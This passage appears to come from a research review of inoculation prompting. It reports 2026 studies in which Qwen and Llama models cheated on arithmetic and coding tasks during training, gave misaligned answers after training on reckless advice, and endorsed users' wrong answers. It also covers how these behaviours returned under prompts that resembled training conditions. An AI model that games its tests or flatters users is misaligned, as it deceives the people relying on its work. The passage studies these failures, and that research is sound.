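Reinforcement learning experiments have produced conflicting results. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated on nearly every arithmetic puzzle during training, when the prompt contained a sentence hinting at the loophole. They almost stopped cheating once the researchers removed that sentence. In coding tests in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), inoculated models still cheated on 23% to 45% of tasks, depending on the prompt. Without any countermeasure, the rate was 49.8% under the prompt used in training.

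Inoculation also leaves the behaviour in the model. Wichers and colleagues inoculated Llama against the ambiance cue, but when they told it at test time that reviews with that cue score higher, it relied on the cue more than an ordinary student did. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that unwanted behaviour returned under the original prompt and close paraphrases, and that some harmless-looking prompts also raised the rate of bad answers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring the behaviour back most strongly when they put the model in an internal state like the one it had during training, and that similar wording was a poorer predictor.

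An English training instruction can bring back the unwanted behavior if it appears in a later prompt. This matters more for a chatbot, whose users write their own prompts, than for a film-review classifier, whose trainer writes them all. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) tried to prevent this by replacing the English instruction with an invented token that users cannot type. They taught the frozen model the token's meaning, used the token as the training prompt, and deleted it before release. After training on reckless sports advice, a Qwen model inoculated in English gave misaligned answers to 32% of general questions when the English instruction returned, compared with 0.1% for the model inoculated with the token.

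The token worked less well on sycophancy, which is closer to the behavior that models learn from human raters. With the token, the Qwen model endorsed a user's wrong answer 27.4% of the time, only slightly less than the 29.8% without inoculation. An English prompt reduced the rate to 17.7%.
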